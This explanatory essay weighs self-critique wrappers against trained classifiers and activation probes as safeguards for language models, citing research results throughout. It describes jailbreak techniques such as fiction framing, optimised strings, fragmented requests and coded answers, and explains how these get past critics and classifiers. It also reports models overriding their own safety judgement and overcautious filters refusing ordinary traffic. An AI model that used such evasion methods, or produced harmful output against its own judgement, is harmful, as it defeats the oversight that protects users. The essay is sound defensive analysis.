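# Should deployers count on inference-time self-critique as a safety layer?

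## How self-critique wrappers work and what they are meant to stop

A self-critique wrapper is code that sends a large language model's output back to the same model to judge, and sometimes to rewrite, while the system is in use. The base model answers the user, and the critic is the model call that judges the answer. Developers train base models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon, but that training sometimes fails. A wrapper gives deployers a second chance to catch the failure. It is also easy to add, since in its simplest form it needs only some code and another model call, with no training data or access to the model's internals.

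A user of a homework assistant might ask for instructions for making a poisonous gas, presented as a scene for a novel. The base model's training would make it refuse the plain request but doesn't stop it from answering the fictional version, so it writes a scene that contains working instructions. Instead of showing this answer to the user immediately, a self-critique wrapper holds it back and calls the model again. The second call includes the answer, perhaps the request, and an instruction to judge whether the text would help someone do harm. If the model judges the text harmful, the wrapper substitutes a refusal or orders a rewrite that keeps the scene but removes the chemistry. The user still receives the instructions if the model wrongly judges the text harmless.

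The wrapper depends entirely on that verdict, which comes from the model that has just failed on the same request. The model might do better the second time if recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, a hypothesis that Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identify as the basis of the whole approach in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

### The loop and its origin

The standard form of the procedure comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model, M, does all the work:

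1. M receives the request x and produces a first answer, y₀.
2. M receives x, the current answer yₜ and instructions for criticising it, and produces feedback fₜ.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit of rounds, the loop ends and returns yₜ.
4. Otherwise M receives x with all the earlier answers and feedback, produces a revised answer yₜ₊₁, and the loop goes back to step 2.

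Madaan and colleagues set the limit at four rounds. Each round of feedback and revision adds two model calls to the original one, so one round takes three calls in total and two rounds take five. A wrapper that judges the answer but never revises it needs only two. Step 3 is a problem when the loop is used for safety, because Self-Refine returns the latest draft when the rounds run out, even if the last critique was negative. That is acceptable if the draft is slow code but not if it is a harmful answer, so a safety version should refuse in that case.

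Self-Refine was designed to improve output quality. Its seven test tasks included dialogue, code optimisation and school mathematics, and nobody was trying to defeat the critic in any of them. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its mathematics score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic mostly failed to notice mistakes in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points.

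In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to fix its answer without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. They also found that some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop, while others had started with a poor prompt and supplied the missing instructions in the feedback. On one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, a better first prompt scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no convincing success with prompted feedback except on tasks unusually well suited to it. They identified the feedback itself as the bottleneck.

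Those results come from models that are now old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on newer models and found better results. On logic puzzles where a model can check a proposed solution against explicit constraints, self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it turned a right answer wrong in up to 13.25% of cases. The strongest model gained least, perhaps because it had fewer errors to fix. One objection still applies to the newer models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique from a second call does not become external evidence just because the call was separate. Without an independent observation, it is another inference from nearly the same record.

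It is unclear how far this carries over to safety, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Stav and colleagues included a safety task. Some harms can be checked in roughly the way a logic puzzle can, such as whether a text contains steps for making a poison. Harm that depends on a concealed purpose is much harder to check. A safety wrapper has an easier job than a mathematics corrector in one respect, since it can discard a bad answer without having to produce a better one. But the critic must still detect that the answer is bad, which the mathematics critics failed to do.

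### When the check runs and what it triggers

The timing of a check determines what the critic can see and what it can still prevent. If the check runs before the answer, the model has only the request to examine. It judges what the user seems to want, and the wrapper refuses the request if the purpose looks harmful. This is self-critique only in a loose sense, because there is no output to criticise yet. An early check avoids generating answers to requests that are refused. However, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research) that it misses hostile text that arrives later through retrieved documents, stored memory or tool output.

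Other variants check the answer while the model is still generating it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes one such method, Progressive Self-Reflection. Checking during generation can cut a harmful answer short, but it requires repeated evaluation. Some methods that work at this stage also need token probabilities or internal activations, which a company renting a model over the internet may not have.

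In the gas example, the check happens after the model writes the answer and before the user sees it. LLM Self Defense also checks at this stage, by asking a model to label a finished text harmful or harmless. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) groups such methods as "self-examination" whether the judge is the same model or a different one built for safety. This grouping is convenient for engineers, but it obscures the choice deployers face between the model's own verdict and a separate classifier, which is a different model trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Checking at this stage lets the critic read the complete answer but makes the user wait.

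A check can also run after the user has received the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's self-assessment method, which appends a short instruction after each reply to obtain, among other things, a priority score for human review. This does not stop the first harmful answer, but it can help people find the account behind it.

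An agent, meaning a system in which a model takes actions such as running code or sending email, may have already deleted a file or sent a message by the time a critic reads its final answer. Mia and colleagues note that a check on the output cannot reliably detect or reverse such actions. A wrapper for an agent therefore has to judge each action before it happens, which multiplies the number of critic calls.

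When an answer fails the critique, the wrapper can block it, rewrite it, or flag it for a person to review. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes output guards, which block answers, from output refinement, which may also revise them. A mistaken block denies the user a legitimate answer. A mistaken rewrite may be worse in one way, because the user can receive a weakened answer without knowing it was changed. A mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user, so a deployer can set a critic to flag answers on much weaker evidence than it would need to block them.

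The amount of computation a check needs also depends on where the critic reads the material. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it can continue the conversation without processing the earlier text again. A follow-up review reuses this cache by putting the request for critique in the same conversation, right after the answer. The model then has to process little more than a short instruction and a verdict. A fresh-context review opens a new conversation and presents the same material as someone else's input, so the model has to process all of it again. The follow-up review needs less computation, but the critic's context still contains everything the attacker wrote, and the conversation presents the answer as the critic's own.

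### Two things that resemble a wrapper

Developers can use critiques to train a model before deployment. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and is then trained on the revisions. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) distinguish training-time correction, which updates the model's parameters, from post-hoc correction, which changes only the output. *Think Twice, Generate Once* notes that Constitutional AI's critique step can also run at inference time.

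Training can make a model better at writing code without making it a dependable judge of finished code. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports on a coding model that improved after training on critiques. In a test of self-critique, the model wrote ten solutions to each problem and critiqued each solution 64 times. Choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement.

Reasoning models also closely resemble self-critique wrappers. Their developers train them to write out a long stretch of thinking before each answer, and that thinking may well include a remark that the request looks dangerous, but no outside code acts on the remark. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) documents models that override their own safety judgement and produce the unsafe answer. A wrapper has the advantage that ordinary code enforces the verdict, although the verdict may be wrong. More thinking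 does not by itself make a model safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose coverage ends in June 2025, concludes that leading reasoning models often had safety weaknesses as great as those of other models, or greater.

### The attacks, and how testers keep score

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, like the request for a scene in a novel. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from its user's task. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it also bypasses an explicit safety policy. An injection that makes a shopping agent favour one brand of shoes would not qualify. A critic that looks for harmful content would probably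 miss it too, since a shoe recommendation is harmless on its face. To catch it, the critic would have to compare the output with what the user asked for.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, defines a successful jailbreak of a system with an output guard as one where the guard allows the answer and a judge finds that the answer meets the attacker's harmful goal. The attacker therefore has to get past both the base model's training and the guard. In a self-critique wrapper, the same model writes the answer and acts as the guard.

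The main measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard flags or blocks. A rate of 1% means 10,000 mistakes in a million harmless conversations. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the whole system refuses in full or in part, so it includes refusals that come from the base model's own training. Wang and colleagues also measure added delay, the average response time with the guard minus the average without it.

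A defence's attack success rate means little without the rate at which it rejects harmless prompts. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences, and a filter named Prompt Guard cut attack success to zero but also rejected all 250 harmless prompts in the test.

How often the undefended system fails matters as much. In the same study, an undefended agent gave harmful help on 3.67% of plainly harmful prompts; with a different set of requests and nine methods of attack, the undefended average was 34%. If a system with a wrapper gives harmful help on 3% of plainly harmful requests, the wrapper may have contributed almost nothing. Its contribution is the drop in that rate from the undefended system to the defended one under the same attack.

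Even that figure applies only to a particular test. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of 272 studies, treat every result as a joint property of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge that scores the answers. Changing any of these can change the result. Attack success can also be low because the model lacks ability. On the five smaller models that the team ran itself, 20.3% of requests drew a harmful answer when worded plainly but a harmless one after an attack had rewritten them, compared with 4.2% on six commercial models. In some of these cases, the rewritten request was too hard for the model to follow.

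Tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. In a fixed test, researchers run a set of known attack prompts against the defended system and count the successes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular defence in place. Automated searches, which change each attempt in light of the system's last response, fall between the two. Hong and colleagues describe them as needing more queries than fixed prompts. Such a search is adaptive in the strict sense only if it targets the wrapper as well as the base model. A good score on a fixed test shows that a defence stops attacks whose creators may not have known about it, but attackers will soon know about a deployed safeguard.

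### Three positions on what to do with them

There are three views on how deployers should use self-critique:

- Deployers can rely on a self-critique wrapper as a safeguard, because a model capable of writing a harmful answer usually also has the knowledge to recognise one.
- Deployers should replace it with separately trained classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because a model that has just failed is a poor judge of its own failure.
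- Deployers should keep self-critique as one monitoring signal among several, because it can find misuse that other methods miss even if it is too weak to guard the door.

The disagreement is about four points. The first is how much protection self-critique adds against known attacks, and how much it increases refusals, delay and computation. The second is whether that protection lasts once attackers adapt to it. The third is how often the critic approves answers on which the base model has already failed. The fourth is how much deployers should rely on self-critique as one layer of a defence in which harm occurs only if every safeguard fails.

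## The case for relying on the model's own judgement

A language model can often identify a text as harmful even when an attacker has just tricked it into writing that text. The case for relying on self-critique rests on this observation. If it holds, a deployer doesn't have to teach the model anything new about harm, and only needs code that prompts the model to check its output and blocks whatever it labels harmful.

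*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) makes the boldest case, calling self-evaluation the "current strongest defense against unsafe inputs, even when attacked". In its tests, models evaluating their inputs and outputs still recognised attacks that contained an optimised string of characters, while commercial moderation services and Llama Guard, a separately trained classifier, failed on them. The comparison covers only classifiers available in 2024, and the paper acknowledges that the evaluating model can also be attacked.

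### The gap between judging and generating

Models can recognise a request as harmful and still produce a harmful answer. This is the puzzle in the title of *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), which introduced a defence called SAGE. *SDGO* (2025) measured this gap by comparing how often models recognised harmful requests with how often they resisted them when answering. Qwen2.5-72B recognised every harmful request but resisted only 21% of them. Almost every model tested had such a gap, and the most common case was a model judging a request harmful and producing the harmful answer anyway.

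One explanation is that answering and judging put different pressures on the model. A model learns to continue text in a probable way, and safety training then teaches it to avoid some of those continuations. If an attack gets the model to open with an agreeable phrase, the probable continuation is also agreeable. *Think Twice, Generate Once* draws on earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so it does little to stop the model after that. When the model is asked to classify the same text, it has no agreeable opening to continue.

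Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence that models rely on at least partly different weights to produce harmful answers and to recognise harmful requests. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, collecting harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and estimating how much each weight contributed to them. Then they set to zero the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, but the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

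This is good evidence that recognition can survive when generation changes, but weaker evidence that it survives an attack. Pruning doesn't change the critic's input, whereas a jailbreak is text that the critic may also have to read.

The figures from *SDGO* also need some care, because they concern requests, while most wrappers judge answers. Judging answers could well be easier, since working instructions for a poison are recognisable whatever story surrounded the request. *Think Twice, Generate Once* provides some direct evidence on this. It scored models' own output by comparing the probabilities they gave to the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Scores clustered near zero for ordinary tasks and were clearly higher for harmful text. This held reasonably well even for a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning.

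A more basic problem is that a perfect score on harmful requests is weak evidence by itself, since a model that called everything harmful would also get one. The critic must also pass harmless material, and in the earliest test of a self-critique wrapper, one of the two critics did this badly.

*SDGO* uses the model's own judgement as a reward in training, so that the model learns to refuse what it would judge harmful. A developer who closes the gap between judgement and refusal this way gets a safer base model, but leaves less for a wrapper to catch.

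### LLM Self Defense: label the finished answer

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest design. A wrapper puts the finished answer, without the request, into a fixed question that asks whether the text is harmful. The same model, or another one, replies yes or no in a fresh call, and the wrapper withholds the answer if the reply is yes. The results are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but later work still uses the method as a baseline.

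If the critic isn't given the request, it sees the attacker's words only if the answer repeats them. It also can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from the same chemistry supplied to someone who has announced a plan to use it.

Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They got the harmful answers from GPT-3.5 by framing requests as fictional or well-meaning, and from Llama 2 by making it continue from an agreeable opening. Each model then labelled its own answers, GPT-3.5 with 99% accuracy and Llama 2 with 94.6%. Both caught 98% of their own harmful answers, so Phute and colleagues describe the attack success rate as "virtually 0".

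Every harmful text in the test was one that the base model had already produced. The remaining 2% is therefore how often the critic passes a harmful answer once the base model has failed. That is the right thing to measure, but the sample is tiny, and one miss in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The researchers also picked Llama 2's harmful answers by hand for being explicitly harmful, which would make them easier to spot than borderline ones. They tried to include an attack that optimises a string of characters against the model, but couldn't get it to work. They ran no other defence for comparison, arguing that theirs was simpler and faster than methods that generate an answer several times.

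Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet, when the question came before the text. Moving the question after the text cut that to 9%, but Llama 2 still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers. GPT-3.5 made no errors on Llama 2's texts and one on its own. In this small test, the quality of the judge mattered much more than whether it had written the text.

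### Self-refine for jailbreaks: critique, then rewrite

A label can only be used to block an answer. In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tried to repair the answer instead, by applying the Self-Refine loop to jailbreaks. In their version, a separately trained cost model scores each answer for harmfulness. The base model criticises and rewrites the answer only if the score is too high, and the loop ends when an answer passes or the rounds run out.

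Kim and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on 619 jailbreak prompts, including role-play, instructions not to refuse, harmful requests disguised as another task, and prompts found by automated search. Repeated sampling produced 2,623 answers per model. The results are now old, but they were striking for their time. One round of critique and rewriting cut the attack success rate from 79.7% to 5.3% on Zephyr and from 74.1% to 2.0% on Starling, two models with little safety training. On Llama 2, which had thorough safety training, the rate fell from 11.9% to zero. The best of the three other defences, SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, left the rate near 48% on both Zephyr and Starling.

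Most of the remaining failures occurred during the rewrite. The critique correctly identified the problem, but the model followed the attacker's instructions again because the original request was still in the prompt. Kim and colleagues reduced these failures by enclosing the request and the answer in a data format, so that the model would treat them as material to work on rather than instructions. With this change, the attack success rate after one round was 1.8% on Zephyr and 0.5% on Starling.

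The rewrites did not always make answers less helpful. A reward model trained to score helpfulness rated Zephyr's safe answers higher with the plain loop than without any defence (5.44 against 5.01), but it rated Starling's lower (4.18 against 4.47). Human raters also compared answers, but they agreed with one another too little for the results to be usable.

But the experiment doesn't show that a model can detect its own harmful answers, because the cost model selects which ones need revision. The loop also supplies the first words of the critique, which assume that the answer has a problem. Kim and colleagues added these words because models without much safety training tended to overlook the harm and approve answers that followed the user's prompt. For those models, then, the gap between judging and generating was too unreliable to depend on.

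The cost model also does the scoring, so if it wrongly passes a harmful answer, the loop leaves that answer alone and the results count it as safe. It classified about 96% of answers correctly on a standard test set, but a loop that retries until this one model passes an answer will tend to find harmful answers that it misclassifies. Answers were also limited to 128 tokens, so the results could not include harm that would have appeared later in a longer answer. The experiment does show that a model can usually write a safe version once something else has flagged the first one as harmful. This matches findings in mathematics, where self-correction worked much better with outside information about which answers were wrong.

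### Progressive Self-Reflection: check, backtrack and continue

*Think Twice, Generate Once* moves the check into the middle of the answer. Its method, Progressive Self-Reflection, stops the base model every K tokens, with K set to 32 in the main experiments, and puts the text so far into a short question about whether it is harmful. The model doesn't write out a verdict. The wrapper reads the probabilities of the next word and compares two of them:

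- If p("harmless") ≥ p("harmful"), the wrapper discards the question and the model continues its answer.
- If p("harmful") is larger, the wrapper deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed, and the model tries again from there or gives a safe fallback.

The number of checks, N, is adjustable. Eight checks, one every 32 tokens, cover the first 256 tokens of an answer, but answers in the jailbreak tests could run to 512. If N is unlimited, checking continues to the end of the answer.

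In the headline results, attack success fell from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Both results come from a single test in which the attacker has already supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. This test suits the method unusually well because there is already harmful text to find at the first check. Results varied much more across eight published jailbreak methods. The table gives attack success rates without checks and with unlimited checks.

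| Type of attack | Llama, no checks | Llama, checked | Qwen, no checks | Qwen, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters (GCG) | 73.9% | 15.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 72.9% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 28.6% | 18.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| Rewording and nested scenarios (ReNeLLM) | 80.5% | 23.9% | 47.2% | 9.9% |
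| Request disguised as encrypted code (CodeChameleon) | 96.4% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 30.2% |
| Layered fiction (DeepInception) | 86.6% | 29.1% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| A few harmful examples (ICA) | 49.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Very many harmful examples (MSJ) | 48.6% | 0.3% | 36.2% | 8.4% |

On both models, the checks did worst against disguised code. They also did badly against a separate set of attacks framed as language games, where 46.2% still succeeded on Llama and 84.8% on Qwen. The paper's explanation is that the method can only catch what the model recognises as harmful. This is a serious limit for the whole approach, because a disguise that gets past safety training may also get past the check.

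Self-reflection compares fairly well with trained guardrails. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, self-reflection with unlimited checks beat Llama Guard on all eight attacks. Against NemoGuard, the strongest guardrail overall, it did better on three attacks, worse on three and equally well on two. *Think Twice, Generate Once* says that self-reflection outperforms guardrails given enough computation, but the result against NemoGuard looks like a draw. Self-reflection barely changed scores on summarisation, mathematics and general knowledge, but the results table leaves those scores blank for the guardrails, so it is hard to compare how the two approaches affect ordinary users.

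Frequent checks slow down every answer, so a small neural network uses the base model's internal activations to predict the fewest checks needed to catch harm on each request. It predicts few or none for requests that look harmless. The researchers trained it by running the checking process on harmful and harmless prompts and recording when it first raised a flag. On Llama, the predictor reduced attack success to 8% and took 4,000 seconds to run on a set of harmless summarisation tasks, compared with 10% and 4,822 seconds for a single fixed check per answer.

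So the predictor works, but the safeguard now depends on a trained classifier that uses the request to set how closely the model examines its own answer. If the classifier mislabels a harmful request as harmless, the answer may get hardly any self-critique.

### MetaSC: rewrite the critic's instructions

The designs so far use a fixed question or set of instructions that someone has to write well. *MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) automates that writing. The base model answers, criticises its answer against a short written specification, and revises it. Another model call then uses the whole exchange to rewrite the specification for the next request. The first specification is "safety and harmless". Within one step it becomes a full sentence about preventing injury and discouraging illegal acts, and later changes are smaller.

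Gallego tested MetaSC, which rewrites the critique's specification, on six open models with 52 role-play attacks. Llama Guard 3 scored each answer as safe or unsafe. MetaSC improved most on a fixed critique where that critique was weak. On Mistral 7B, 4% of answers were safe with a system prompt asking for harmless answers, 35% with a fixed critique and 88% with MetaSC. On Hermes 405B, the fixed critique reached 97% and MetaSC 100%, a difference of only one or two answers. On eight broader safety tasks with ten examples each, including keeping secrets and admitting ignorance, the average rating out of five was 4.17 with a system prompt, 4.26 with a fixed critique and 4.46 with MetaSC.

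The jailbreak test contained no harmless requests, so it could not penalise a specification for becoming too strict. The instruction for rewriting the specification is always written as if the last critique was insufficient, even when it was fine, so strictness can build up unnoticed. In live use, the specification also depends on recent traffic, and no outside signal confirms that a change was an improvement, so an attacker who sends enough requests might be able to influence the rules.

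### How much of the practical case has been tested

Supporters of self-critique wrappers say that the wrappers need no training or second model, that a deployer can change the policy by editing a prompt, and that the critic improves whenever the base model does. These advantages are attractive, particularly to a small company that rents its model, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

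LLM Self Defense and the fixed version of Progressive Self-Reflection work without training or a second model, and were tested that way. The other results depended on extra parts. The self-refine experiment needed a trained cost model, and the faster version of Progressive Self-Reflection needs a trained predictor. In the jailbreak tests, MetaSC used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the specification because some of the weaker models could not follow the instructions for that step. A company could probably use a capable base model instead, but Gallego's main results don't come from that setup. Gallego also says, without measuring it, that MetaSC needs little extra computation, although a full cycle takes four model calls instead of the usual one.

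The claim about editing a prompt rests mostly on argument. None of these experiments changed a rule and then checked that the critic blocked what was newly forbidden and allowed what was newly permitted. MetaSC comes closest, showing that different written criteria lead to different revisions. In LLM Self Defense, just moving the question from one side of the text to the other changed Llama 2's false-positive rate from 42% to 9%. A deployer would therefore have to measure the critic again after every edit, which takes much longer than the edit itself.

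The idea that the critic improves with each new model is the most important of the four, because it would mean that a wrapper gets stronger without extra work while a trained classifier goes out of date. The test of LLM Self Defense offers a little support, since GPT-3.5 was a far better critic than the small Llama 2. But those were two different models available at about the same time, and none of these studies followed a critic across successive releases. The newest models in the Progressive Self-Reflection tests, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024.

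The Qwen results don't improve steadily with size either. When the attacker supplied the beginning of the answer, unlimited checks prevented about 93% of otherwise successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model, 77% on the 14-billion and 84% on the 32-billion. When another model refined the prompts, about a fifth of attacks still succeeded at all three sizes.

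## The case for separately trained classifiers

The main argument for a separately trained classifier is that its developer can correct its mistakes through training. If the classifier passes a harmful answer, the developer can add similar examples to the training data, retrain it and measure whether the mistake has gone away. When a self-critique wrapper passes one, the deployer can reword the critic's instructions, but that may not help. A classifier doesn't need to be more capable than the base model to have this advantage, and most of the classifiers discussed below are smaller than the models they protect.

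The two models also have different jobs. Developers train a base model to help whoever is talking to it, and a jailbreak takes advantage of that. A classifier only produces a score, and its training data can include many jailbreaks labelled as harmful, so the story that got the base model to answer might raise the score. Supporters therefore expect it to be hard to get past a classifier with a jailbreak that works on the base model. But the classifier still reads text written by the attacker, who can look for wording that lowers the score. Developers can only find out how hard that is by having people try.

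### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version. It was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. These are much more worrying than a trick that unlocks one answer, because a person without expertise would need many reliable answers to make a chemical weapon.

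Anthropic built the classifiers in four steps:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", which is a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products.
2. A language model that has had no training to refuse writes requests and answers for every category on both lists.
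3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. Researchers train the classifiers on the results, together with a pool of harmless material.

The list of permitted content mattered for catching attacks as well as for avoiding false alarms. Including examples generated from it improved robustness by more than 40% in one test. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking harmless requests, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

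The finished system has two filters. The input filter checks the request. After each token the base model writes, the output filter predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when its score crosses a threshold. The user can start reading immediately, but some harmful text may get out before the filter reacts. In a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

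Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

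A later version, for chemical weapons only, was far more practical. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the base model's own training. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers had tested only the prototype, so the 95% figure comes from a fixed test.

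The same study comes close to directly comparing self-critique with trained classifiers. To guard a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions for judging requests and answers but no extra training. They tested the instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, added the fewest refusals, and needed the least computation. The prompted Sonnet improved with more worked examples but still did not match the trained Haiku.

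In another experiment, classifiers trained from a version of Haiku that had never been an assistant did better than classifiers trained from the finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues think that safety training gives a model its own tendencies in judging harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, and that these interfere with applying a narrower written rule. A self-critique wrapper always uses the finished assistant, so it has this problem too.

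Training a classifier for the task seems to matter more than using a different model. The prototype's classifiers started as copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

The contest was narrow, though, and Anthropic designed both sides of it. It covered only chemical weapons, the subject the researchers had trained the classifiers on. They had not trained the classifiers to detect a plan for robbing a bank, for example, which a general-purpose critic might well catch. A deployer who replaces self-critique with classifiers has to decide in advance which harms to train them for.

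### Why the classifier needs to see the conversation

The output filter read the answer without the request, as the critic in *LLM Self Defense* did. Anthropic's next round of testing showed that this was a serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the old system. One kind splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material, so the input filter misses it. The other gets the base model to answer in coded or figurative language, which can look innocent to a filter without the context needed to interpret it.

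Both kinds of disguise tend to make the base model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Incorrect chemistry is of little use to an attacker. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage, which worried the researchers.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it. It checks the request first, then keeps checking as the answer arrives. The researchers didn't need a new training method, since the existing input filter already worked well when they gave it the whole exchange. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of filters, because a model the size of Haiku was now reading the answers too.

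Designers of self-critique wrappers face the same tradeoff, because giving the critic more context also exposes it to the attacker's words. The extra context seems worth the exposure for a classifier trained on jailbreaks, but it may not be for a critic without that training, which hasn't learned to treat the attacker's story as a warning sign.

### A cheap check for everyone, an expensive one for a few

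Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which decides whether to block them.

Because the small classifier can't block anything itself, its false alarms waste some computation but don't affect users. The researchers could therefore set it to flag anything slightly suspicious, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Total computation fell to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed. Much of that saving came from a newer model and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier by itself needed a third of the computation the old one did.

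By this point the small classifier, which still had to process all the text, accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. The next improvement was to replace it with something that does very little text processing.

### The linear probe

While a language model processes text, it produces a large set of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a small trained classifier that reads those activations. The base model has to compute them anyway, so the probe gets a detailed description of the conversation almost for free. After token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

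p(harmful | x₁ … xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here x₁ … xₜ is the text so far, and ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The raw score zₜ is the weighted sum Wᵀψₜ + b, and the function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to produce a score after every token. A conversation that ends with weapon instructions may start with an ordinary question. Penalising the probe for scoring that opening as harmless would train it to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

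They first averaged the raw scores over the last M tokens, with M set to 16, so that one odd token can't set off the alarm. The averaged score is z̄ₜ. They then gave each token its own weight in the training loss:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the innocent opening low scores without penalty, provided that its scores rise when the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single alarm is enough to interrupt the answer in live use.

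In the researchers' worked example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe also did well on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (organised attempts to break the safeguards). About 1.4% of attacks got past it, a lower rate than for the small classifier from the cascade and almost as low as for the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, nobody had designed these earlier attacks to fool a probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

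The probe falls between self-critique and a separate classifier. Like self-critique, it uses the base model's own processing of the conversation, and it would benefit from judging being easier than generating. But it classifies the model's activations instead of relying on a written verdict, so an attacker who gets the model to say that an answer is safe hasn't necessarily evaded the probe. To evade it, the attacker has to change those activations in a direction that the probe's developers haven't disclosed.

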